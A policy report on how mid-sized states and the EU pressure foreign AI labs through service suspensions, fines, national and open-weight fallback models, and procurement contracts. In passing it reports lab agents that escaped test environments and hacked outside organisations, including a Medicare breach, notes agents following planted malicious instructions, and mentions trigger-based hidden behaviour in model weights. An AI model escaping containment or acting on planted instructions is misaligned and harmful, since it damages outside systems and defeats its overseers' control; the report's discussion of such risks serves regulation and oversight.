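On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed the service in Italy. On 11 April the Garante published a list of conditions for reopening, most of them due by the end of the month. One condition, which might have been ruinous, concerned OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. The Garante let the company rely on "legitimate interest" instead of asking everyone for consent, so OpenAI didn't have to retrain anything. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

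The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante announced a €15 million penalty and ordered a six-month publicity campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, a law firm's commentary, lists failing to report the March 2023 leak and training without a legal basis among the alleged breaches. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

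The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, it held that Italy had no right to judge the company, and did not find OpenAI innocent. EU privacy law generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the Garante began its work, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante finished. The suspension had changed the product within a month, while the fine took more than a year and a half to issue and raised no money.

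#### Korea and DeepSeek

DeepSeek entered the Korean market on 15 January 2025 with a privacy policy in Chinese and English only. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission had to contact it by email because it had no representative in the country. The commission found that the app was sending users' prompts to Volcano, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, without telling them. On the commission's advice, DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean stores on the evening of 15 February. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) cites an estimate that about 1.2 million smartphone users in Korea were using DeepSeek in late January. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open to everyone.

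DeepSeek then appointed a representative by the end of February, let users exclude their prompts from training in March, and stopped sending new prompts to Volcano on 10 April. The commission published its findings two weeks later. Asia Business Daily reported that an official, Nam Seok, told reporters DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads once it had accepted and carried out the recommendations. Downloads resumed on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance because the commission had not yet verified that Volcano's copies of the prompts had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

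Christakis and Raj suggest three reasons why DeepSeek cooperated with Korea and not with Italy. The Korean commission was known for severity, having ordered the destruction of an AI model in an earlier case about the payment service Kakao Pay. Korea had stricter rules on domestic representatives. Korea may also have been a more valuable market to DeepSeek than any single European country. The rules on representatives are a poor explanation, because Korea tightened them only in October 2025, months after DeepSeek had complied. The market explanation fits better, since DeepSeek told the Garante that it had never planned to enter Italy. Korea also made it easier for DeepSeek to resume full service, by leaving the website open and telling the company exactly what to fix.

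DeepSeek did comply with one narrow European demand. On 21 May 2025 the Greek authority ordered it to appoint an EU representative, and it did so within a week, after ignoring the requirement for months. The order required a single act that anyone could verify.

#### Southeast Asia and Grok

By early January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexual images. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, Malaysia the next day and the Philippines on 16 January. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, says the three governments moved quickly partly because they had already blocked pornography, gambling or illegal sales and had the legal and technical means ready. The Philippine telecoms regulator acted within 24 hours of a request from the country's cybercrime centre, according to Mitra (2026), in *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms*.

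All three governments lifted their blocks relying on what the company told them. On 21 January, the Philippine centre announced that Grok's developer had said it would no longer allow content manipulation (Reuters, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*, 2026). Malaysia restored access two days later, after X gave commitments at a meeting. The Malaysian regulator said X had "confirmed" that the safeguards were in place (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia kept its block until 1 February and obtained a letter setting out planned measures. Its ministry promised to keep checking and to block Grok again if it found violations (ANTARA, *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). Indonesia's settlement was the most careful of the three because it gave officials a written list to test the product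 against.

#### Brazil and X

Brazil's dispute with the social media platform X is the clearest case of a state using a block to get a domestic representative. X had refused court orders to suspend accounts that a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, linked to disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions. In August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office, which left the court with nobody to serve with its orders. Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a representative and, when it did not, ordered the service suspended on 30 August. X had around 22 million Brazilian users, many of whom moved to a rival network, Bluesky. X eventually blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid 28.6 million reais in fines, and Moraes allowed the service to resume on 8 October.

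### Comparing the cases

Most of the demands were easy to meet. Privacy notices, opt-outs, filters and local lawyers are near the top of the list of nine demands, among those a lab can satisfy in one country. X's owner objected to Brazil's orders on principle, but carrying them out took little engineering. xAI lost some subscribers at most by removing a feature from Grok. No company in the seven cases had to retrain a model or change how it tested the next one, so we can't tell from these cases whether a suspension would be enough to win such a demand.

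The harms were also easy to see or explain. Anyone could look at what Grok was producing, and ChatGPT's users had seen other people's conversation titles on their own screens. Investigators had to trace DeepSeek's data transfers, but "your questions are going to a Chinese company" takes no technical knowledge to understand. A minister who blocks a popular service needs a reason that its users will accept. A weakness in how a lab contains its agents during training is much harder to explain to those users, at least until an agent breaks into something, as in the Medicare case.

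Governments sometimes acted alone and sometimes at the same time as others. Brazil acted alone. Italy was the only country to suspend ChatGPT, though France, Spain and Canada opened inquiries within about two weeks. DeepSeek faced investigations across Europe and bans on government devices in countries including Australia and Canada. So many governments acted against Grok at the same time that nobody can say what any one block achieved. *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok* (Nangoy, 2026) reports that xAI had announced limits two days before the Indonesian block. X announced broader restrictions on 14 January, two days before the Philippine block, so the five-day Philippine suspension may have secured little that the company had not already promised.

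The companies made some changes worldwide but more often kept them local. In April 2023 OpenAI let users everywhere switch off their chat history, but added its age question only in Italy. X's January restrictions stopped all users from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothes, but its blocks on generated images applied only in some countries. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes the Philippine promise as applying to the local market. DeepSeek's behaviour is the clearest evidence against a worldwide effect. Christakis and Raj found in January 2026 that the opt-out it had built for Koreans was still missing from its service in Europe, where governments had asked for less or pressed less effectively.

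Six of the seven suspensions ended with a concession, but six in seven is not a reliable success rate because we know only about disputes that became public. If a lab quietly meets a demand after a telephone call, no suspension follows, and if a ministry drops a demand because the lab threatens to leave, there is usually no announcement. Four of the seven also involve companies controlled by one man, who deals with governments in an unusual way. The cases do show that states with mid-sized markets can get small changes from a foreign AI company within weeks, even with blocks that are easy to evade.

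Past blocks are a weaker guide to a confrontation with a leading lab now. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, the service was four months old and few Italian firms depended on it. Blocking it in Korea today would do Korean citizens and firms far more harm, so the lab would be less likely to believe the threat. A partial suspension avoids much of that problem. Korea stopped DeepSeek's app from gaining new users but let existing users keep using it, which threatened the company's growth with little harm to the public. A regulator could do the same to a leading lab by suspending new subscriptions, or only the feature that caused the harm.

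### What a very large market adds

The EU has the size that the other governments lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing to provide information or giving misleading answers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

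For OpenAI, the ceiling based on its 2025 revenue would be

*0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million,*

or about 17,000 times the largest fine under Korea's AI Basic Act. The calculation uses turnover in the financial year before the decision, so a fine imposed in 2027 would reflect the labs' much larger sales in 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone would put its ceiling above $488 million. Both companies have Irish subsidiaries, which makes collection far easier than it was with Clearview. The Commission alone enforces these rules, so a lab can't escape a fine by arguing, as OpenAI did in Rome, that a different country's regulator should have handled the case.

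The Commission is now using the first of these powers. In October its AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

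Some press reports in October called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies. The Commission would still have to establish a breach before it could fine either company.

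The Commission's case may fail at that stage because the AI Act exempts research, and both labs' agents escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the incidents fall outside the law. Bloomberg's sources countered that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The case is probably strongest if the tested model was already on sale in Europe, or was a version of one that was, because the developer then had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. If the model was purely experimental, the exemption is a serious obstacle that a bigger fine wouldn't remove.

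The EU's very large market has so far enabled it to get answers about how labs contain their agents, which is closer to the expensive end of the list than anything in the seven suspensions. Nobody can yet attribute a change in the labs' conduct to the Commission. The process has also been slow. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still reading replies in December, while Manila had blocked and restored Grok in five days. Part of the delay is due to the difficulty of the subject, since an official can check an image filter in an afternoon but needs engineers and internal records to judge a lab's containment.

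The power to withdraw a model from sale would put far more pressure on a lab than the fine, because the EU accounts for much more of a lab's business than Korea or Indonesia does. Using it would also cut European companies off from a model that many of them use every day, and the best European substitute is Mistral's. The fine is the more believable threat as long as those companies have no better substitute.

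## Keeping a fallback in national and open models

A fallback is what a country would use if a lab's models became unavailable. It might be a national model, a foreign open-weight model running on local machines, or another lab's service. A fallback can help a state even if the state never uses it, because a lab has more reason to believe a threat to block its models when the block would do the country less harm. But the lab has to know about the fallback. A ministry that quietly buys servers and never shows that they work gains no leverage over the lab from them, though they still protect it if it loses access.

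A fallback is still worth having. Under the US directive of June 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, including Mythos, then its most advanced. Less than two weeks earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment essay *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Good relations with the lab did not protect those countries from the directive, which the US later lifted.

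### What a fallback has to do

A fallback must be good enough for the tasks that matter, and that standard varies a lot. A year-old model can summarise letters from the public, but one that looks for flaws in a bank's software has to keep up with whatever attackers are using. A single test score averages over these differences, so an official would learn more by moving a few real tasks to the fallback for a week and seeing which ones fail.

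The country also needs enough computing power to run the fallback for everyone who would need it. A rough estimate of the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, is

*GPUs = tokens a day ÷ 86,400 × peak factor ÷ tokens per second from one GPU*

A fallback that could handle a whole country's casual questions might still be too small to support one profession. Suppose 20 million Koreans each ask ten questions a day, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. If peak traffic is three times the average and one GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second for all its users together, the country would need about 3,500 GPUs. Under the same assumptions about traffic and GPU speed, 100,000 programmers whose AI agents produce five million tokens a day per programmer would need another 8,700. All these inputs are assumptions, so the totals are only illustrative.

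Finally, the fallback can't depend on the party the state is bargaining with. A Korean chatbot that passes questions to OpenAI is no use in a dispute with OpenAI. A downloaded copy of an American open-weight model is better, though the developer can decline to publish the next one. Hardware is a harder problem, since almost every serious alternative runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government controls. A country with plenty of Nvidia chips already installed is well placed for a dispute with an American lab, but less so for a long dispute with the US government, which could block further exports.

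### Korea's national model programme

The Korean government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the project as a tournament. Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the ministry picked five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to test them about every six months, eliminate the weakest and give the survivors more resources until two were left at the end of 2026.

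For the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts. It offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, which they call a rounding error next to what American labs spend.

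#### Naver's foreign components

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. LG came top with 90.2 points out of 100, and NC AI came last. The ministry also disqualified Naver, Korea's largest internet company, because its model used vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder is a smaller network that turns an image or a sound into numbers that the main model can process. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that the ministry accepted that the encoders carried no licensing restrictions, but objected that Naver had not reset their weights and retrained them on its own data. According to Kan and colleagues, Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time, and that the rules on open-source parts had been unclear.

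The requirement makes sense as a test of Korean engineering, but as a test of independence it targeted the wrong component. Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. At worst, it could stop publishing better ones. Meanwhile, the ministry supplied its teams with Nvidia chips. Kan and colleagues judge that Korea's own chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, are still behind Nvidia and AMD in scale, software and availability. They write that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings but can't guarantee itself the newest processors by spending more.

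#### Motif's elimination

With only three teams left, the ministry held an extra contest for a fourth place. The winner was Motif Technologies, a startup with fewer than 30 people, $17 million in funding and 768 Nvidia B200 chips. In August its Motif 3 model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the ministry eliminated the company. The table compares the four Korean scores with the best American score on 1 September, which was 66.

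| Model | Team | Index score | Share of the best American score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif | 47 | 71% | Eliminated |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | 56% | Advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | 53% | Advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | 47% | Advanced |

To reach 95% of the leader's score, a model would have needed about 63. But these percentages depend on the version of the index. A.X K2 scored 9 on the later version, which cut its share of the leader's score from 53% to 14% even though the model had not got worse. "95% of leading performance" therefore means little unless the ministry keeps to one test, and any single test soon becomes too easy.

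Motif lost because of how the ministry weighted the results. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users'. The index made up only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, so Motif's lead over LG came to

*25 × (47 − 31) ÷ 100 = 4 points.*

Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both the experts and the users. The gap between the top and bottom teams was 2.4 points among the experts and 5 among the users. Coming last with users could alone cancel out a 16-point lead on the index.

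The ministry defended the result by saying it wanted models people would use. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, acknowledged Motif's technical strength but said it had done less well on usability and applicability. Lee reports that SK Telecom already ran large commercial services and that Upstage had connected its model to the web portal Daum. Usability and applicability are reasonable things to reward, since a fallback has to work in real offices, but the way the ministry measured them is harder to defend. Kan and colleagues point out that users knew whose model they were testing, and that the experts marked vague qualities such as "future plans", which favour big companies. Some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the benchmark. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표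 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

Any Korean company can still run Motif 3, the best Korean model today, because all four teams published their models' weights in July. But the government stopped supporting the next version when it eliminated Motif's team, and Kan and colleagues think Motif may have to leave the country to find money and computing power.

#### The frontier project and the final round

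Nine days after the results, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that a competition designed a year and a half earlier might no longer suit a field that changes every three to six months. By late September the ministry was reviewing the whole project. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) quotes an opposing lawmaker, Han Dong-hoon, who wrote that American and Chinese models had been advancing all along and "what was lacking was our strategy." Bae's answer was to keep the project and add a much bigger one.

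The Korean government proposes to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier AI project, according to Nam (2026), *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. About 3.9 trillion would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion would buy training data. The GPU budget is roughly $290,000 per GPU, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and much else. The government would take shares in the companies instead of giving them grants, and the companies would have to raise matching private money. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, a lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won (almost $12 billion), of which 11 trillion would be private.

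The ministry first considered giving this work to the two winners of the existing competition, but decided to hold a separate open contest instead. 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, reports Bae's explanation that the winners had expected about 1,000 GPUs each, and that giving them 10,000 or more would have looked like favouritism.

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and researchers to start work on a top-tier Korean model, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The final round of the older competition is still under way. In early October the ministry expected to choose two finalists from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage by the end of the year. However, Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gave the date as February 2027 and said the frontier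 project would start in March. The two finalists can join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries.

*류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) quotes Ryu as saying that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies would be unrealistic, but that Korea can aim to come close to China's best open models. That would be a big improvement on a score of 37. But Korean companies can already download China's open models, so the project would mostly give Korea control over a capability it already has access to. By the time it succeeds, the Chinese models will have improved too.

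### Singapore's SEA-LION and Japan's models

Singapore has spent far less than Korea, for a narrower purpose. AI Singapore, a national research programme, released the first SEA-LION models in December 2023 because leading models handled the region's languages badly. By AI Singapore's count, Southeast Asian languages made up 13% of SEA-LION's training text, compared with 0.5% for Meta's Llama 2. The same month, the government announced S$70 million (about $52 million) for a two-year programme of language and speech models that included SEA-LION. The models cover English, Chinese, Malay, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Filipino, Burmese, Khmer and Lao, and some versions add Javanese and Sundanese.

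| SEA-LION version | Release | What AI Singapore started from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2023 | Nothing; it trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters from scratch |
| 2 | Mid-2024 | Meta's Llama 3 |
| 3 | Late 2024 | Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 |
| 4 | August 2025 | Google's Gemma 3 |
| 4, Qwen edition | November 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B |

After one attempt at training a model from scratch, AI Singapore built its SEA-LION models by taking the strongest suitable foreign model and training it further on regional text. For the Qwen edition, it added more than 100 billion tokens to the 36 trillion Alibaba had already used, an increase of about 0.3%. On release, that edition scored highest among open models with under 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own tests in the region's languages. A compressed version could run on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory.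 GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, built its Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION.

Korea's rules would have eliminated AI Singapore in the first round. But AI Singapore's approach produced a team that has moved its data and tests from one company's model to another's several times, which is useful in bargaining. If Google stopped publishing Gemma, Singapore would know how to switch to another model. However, SEA-LION can be no better at hard reasoning than open models of its size, and Qwen3-32B dates from April 2025. During a dispute, SEA-LION could answer a Thai farmer's questions or translate a clinic's leaflets, but it could not replace Claude for a bank's programmers.

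Japan has spread its efforts more widely. Since 2024 its economy ministry has paid for developers' computing time through a programme called GENIAC. Preferred Networks trained its PLaMo models from scratch, while Rakuten built an early model on Mistral 7B, a French model. Both approaches produce models that are strong in Japanese and can run on a company's own premises. None is near the frontier, and Japan's most ambitious new effort, Noetra, is aimed at robots. A Japanese ministry could use domestic models for paperwork and confidential records, but for the hardest tasks its realistic fallback is another foreign lab or a Chinese model.

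### Chinese open-weight models

On quality alone, the Chinese models are the best open fallback. Motif 3 was ahead of the two strongest American open models, Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra, but Kan and colleagues call it only the best open model from outside China. In October, the gap between Moonshot's K3.1 Pro and the best American model was three index points, about a sixth of the gap between Motif 3 and the leader at the start of September. Price also matters. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) treats African developers' choice of model as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

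A state that turns to these models in a dispute with an American lab then relies on Chinese companies for licences, future releases and honesty about what is in the weights.

The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. A Korean provider charging $20 a month would pass that threshold with about 84,000 subscribers. If ChatGPT closed in Korea, a company that began hosting Kimi for the public would pass it almost immediately and have to negotiate with Moonshot while Korean users urgently needed a replacement. A government can avoid this by negotiating beforehand or choosing a model with a looser licence.

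Future releases are harder to secure. A downloaded model doesn't improve, and Kan and colleagues imagine a company in 2028 stuck with the abilities of 2027 because nobody has published anything better. Chinese labs publish their weights because it suits them, but they or Beijing could decide to stop. American labs might also slow the Chinese labs' progress. In Carnegie's fast-progress scenario, the American labs find ways to stop distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and the Chinese models then fall further behind.

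Running a Chinese model locally keeps users' questions out of China, but it doesn't make the model safe for every use. In September 2025 the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. The tests are now old and CAISI was not a neutral judge, but anyone can repeat them, and a state that plans to use Chinese models should run them on the current versions. Hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger is more worrying, because there is no reliable way to find it by inspecting the weights. That risk is a good reason to keep Chinese models off military networks, but not to rule them out for routine work such as drafting letters.

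A state that threatens a lab can fall back on Chinese open models for most ordinary work, if it has the chips to run them. The Chinese government doesn't answer to OpenAI, and neither it nor Moonshot has an obvious reason to side with the lab in a dispute over incident reports. These models are a much worse fallback in a dispute with China, or for anything a country wouldn't want China to be able to influence.

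### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of a fallback depends on the frontier premium, which Winter-Levy and colleagues define as the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. They combine this premium with the speed of frontier progress to get four possible worlds. The last column of the table is this report's judgement about bargaining with labs, not Carnegie's.

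| Progress | Frontier premium | Carnegie's scenario | Leverage from a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Chokepoint World | Little |
| Slow | Large | Tiered Access | Some, and more if alternatives catch up |
| Fast | Small | Transform or Die | Substantial, if the state keeps replacing the fallback |
| Slow | Small | Adopt for Advantage | The most, but only for cheap demands |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies have systems that nobody else can copy, and the United States has the means and the motive to restrict them. A country that lost access would fall behind quickly, and an open model two generations old would do little to help. The companies would know this, so they would not take the country's threat to block them seriously. Carnegie advises countries in this world to hold a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. A fallback would still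 keep hospitals and tax offices running, which is a good reason to have one even if it wins no concessions.

When frontier models are much better than the fallback but are improving slowly, a national programme of three or four years might produce a useful alternative. A state in this position does better to postpone its expensive demands until the gap has closed.

When frontier models are only slightly better than the fallback, a country loses little by dropping any one lab, whether progress is fast or slow. If progress is fast, the state must be able to test and install a new model every few months because older ones soon fall behind, while if it is slow, one good installation lasts for years. In both cases, a lab can't charge much when free models are nearly as good, so it earns less in the country and has less to lose by leaving. The state's threat to drop the lab is therefore more believable,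 but carrying it out would hurt the lab less. The state can use the threat to get a contact address or an incident report, but probably not a change in how the lab trains its models.

Late 2026 fits none of the four neatly, because progress is fast but the premium depends on the task. For everyday writing and coding, the Chinese models are close enough that many users would hardly notice the switch. In cyber work, open models were still six to seven months behind in October, and cyber capabilities give Washington its strongest reason to restrict the best systems. Kan and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling general access to their most capable models. If they do, a fallback will help a state bargain over ordinary products but do almost nothing for its access to the top ones.

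### The dispute over national champions

Leicht objects that a national champion, a domestic company the state backs to compete with the labs, wastes money and distorts policy. Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. By this reasoning, each won spent on a second-rate model leaves less for putting a first-rate one to use.

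On frontier models, the cost figures support Leicht. In an interview presented by Reed, Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, and favours the attempt. Korea's frontier project would have about a fortieth of that, including private money. Leicht objects to one country trying it alone with a budget that, though large for a ministry, is tiny for a lab.

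A national champion distorts policy partly because it needs customers. The day after the Korean budget passed, 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, quoted the computer scientist Ko Byoung-chul, who wanted the government to become the first customer of Korean AI companies so that they could build a sales record. That may be good for startups, but it is bad for a tax office that ends up with a weaker tool than it could have bought. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier-level model to the national one as soon as they have the choice, so a government that wants them to use the national model may have to push them.

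National champions can also weaken regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for foundation models in the EU's AI Act, after lobbying by Mistral, then seven months old. The duties would also have applied to OpenAI, so by protecting a domestic company the three governments were also protecting American ones. Korea may face a more serious version of this problem. If each of its 10,000 new GPUs does four times the work of an H100, the cluster would reach the AI Basic Act's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 72 days of training. The ministry would then be enforcing safety duties against a company partly owned by the government, and a foreign lab would quickly complain if the ministry treated that company more leniently.

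Defenders of national models start from the danger of having no choice. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies that let a country develop and use AI in line with its own interests, though these needn't involve a national model. It accepts that relying on one superpower is quick and cheap, and can be the most rational course for some states, but warns that these states are exposed if the relationship sours and may have to adopt the superpower's standards. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, a reply to Leicht's proposals for Europe, Caffarra (2026) argues more bluntly that tying European industry to American labs would lead to further capture.

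Skills are a stronger argument for training a national model than they first appear. An official in the Korean industry told Nam that the competition had enlarged the country's pool of talent. People who have trained a large model can judge whether a foreign lab's safety report is plausible, and they can adapt an open model quickly. A country could gain only some of these skills by working on open models, as Singapore does, because AI Singapore's engineers start after most of the training is over.

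The case is even stronger for sensitive uses. A defence ministry can't send war plans to a data centre in Virginia, and it has reason to distrust a downloaded Chinese model. Kan and colleagues conclude that the only complete answer is for a country to train its own model and run it on its own GPUs. Bae argues that in industry, too, cost, speed and security can matter more than having the largest model.

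The two sides are partly arguing about different targets. Leicht is right that one mid-sized country can't buy its way to the frontier, and Korea's vice minister agrees. But a fallback doesn't have to be at the frontier, and a decent one is surprisingly cheap. Kan and colleagues put the computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. Even if salaries and data raised that several times over, the total would be modest for a model that the country's own engineers understand from the training data onward.

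A state that wants leverage over labs should therefore spend first on the chips and staff to run open models at national scale, because no model can serve as a fallback without them. Next, it should keep two or three small teams training their own models, mainly for the skills and the secret work, and let ministries buy whatever works best. Funding a single expensive national champion should be its last priority. Six months of computing support for one team costs the Korean government about 40 billion won, so it could have kept Motif in the programme for less than 1% of what it plans to put into the frontier project.

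## Setting conditions through purchases, partnerships and supply

A government that buys AI can secure terms by contract that it would struggle to enforce by law. By signing, the lab accepts a particular court or arbitrator, which avoids a dispute over whether the buyer's law applies in California. Money is also easier to collect abroad, because American courts generally enforce commercial arbitration awards under the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 parties, whereas they generally don't enforce foreign fines. If a Korean ministry won $5 million from a lab in arbitration in Singapore, it could ask a court in California to seize the lab's money, though more often it could simply withhold payments to the lab.

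### What to put in the contract

| Term | What the lab promises | How the buyer can hold the lab to it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Let an independent auditor check how it handles the buyer's data; give the buyer's testers each new version before it goes live | Refuse to accept or pay for an untested version |
| Notice of changes | Keep the old version running for a year after announcing a replacement | Run the same test questions every week and claim damages if the model has changed |
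| Local processing | Process and store the buyer's data inside the country | Inspect the cloud reseller's local data centre and records |
| Continuity of service | Reserve computing power for the buyer and help it move elsewhere when the contract ends | Claim damages large enough to make a breach unprofitable |
| Incident reports | Report within 72 hours any break-in by its agents to any public body's systems | Claim a fixed sum for each day of delay, or end the contract |

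A lab is unlikely to let every customer's auditors read its training records, but it may accept audits of the service it sells. There is a precedent in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks to secure rights of inspection and audit in contracts for services that support their critical functions.

Buyers need notice before a model is retired because its replacement can break a system that worked with the old version. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice, which is enough for a startup, but a tax office may need longer just to finish its security review.

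The incident clause should also cover the lab's internal agents, because one of them caused the Medicare breach. The ministry and the lab can agree to define incidents this way without waiting for parliament.

Local processing keeps data in the country's own data centres, but American law can require an American company to hand over data that it controls abroad.

### Terms that governments have obtained

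Governments have secured their firmest conditions by requiring companies to meet them before they can sell to the state. Korean public bodies could buy cloud services only from providers certified under the government's Cloud Security Assurance Program, which required providers to keep public data and the machines that process it in Korea. Microsoft was certified in December 2024, and Google and Amazon followed within months, all at the lowest of three security levels.

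Japanese ministries normally choose cloud services from a security register called ISMAP, which a provider can join only after an approved outside auditor has examined it. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Japan's Digital Agency on an AI tool for civil servants, and said it was taking steps towards ISMAP registration. The Digital Agency has also given ministries checklists for choosing AI suppliers and writing contracts with them. The terms in these checklists bind a lab only if a ministry copies them into a signed contract.

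Partnerships usually give a state less leverage. OpenAI describes a July 2025 memorandum with the Singapore Tourism Board on using AI to run tourism more efficiently and personalise visitors' trips. Such a memorandum normally records an intention and creates no duty to deliver anything. Singapore could gain more leverage through its subsidies. Its enterprise agency helps more than 1,000 small companies pay for Microsoft's AI tools, and it could limit that help to tools from suppliers that accept its terms on notice and incidents.

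None of the three governments appears to publish what it pays a frontier lab. A rough ceiling is

*share = officials × yearly price per official ÷ the lab's yearly revenue*

At an assumed $300 a year each, ChatGPT for Singapore's 150,000 or so public officers would cost $45 million. That is 0.35% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI earned in 2025, according to Stan. Subscriptions for Japan's roughly 290,000 regular national officials would equal 0.7% of that revenue, and subscriptions for Korea's 1.2 million public servants, including teachers and police, would equal 2.8%. Few governments would buy for everyone, and OpenAI's revenue has grown since, so the actual shares are probably much smaller, though agents that work all day could raise spending. Brookings suggests binding, reciprocal procurement between middle powers, which would give them a larger order to bargain with.

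Even a large customer can't always get a lab to change its policies. In February 2026 the US defense department told Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. Purchases by a ministry in Seoul or Singapore won't change a policy that a lab considers a matter of principle. But audits and notice periods are ordinary commercial terms, and a lab that wants hospitals and banks as customers has a reason to accept them, because it can then show that a careful government already trusts it.

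### Higher prices, rationed supply and cut-offs

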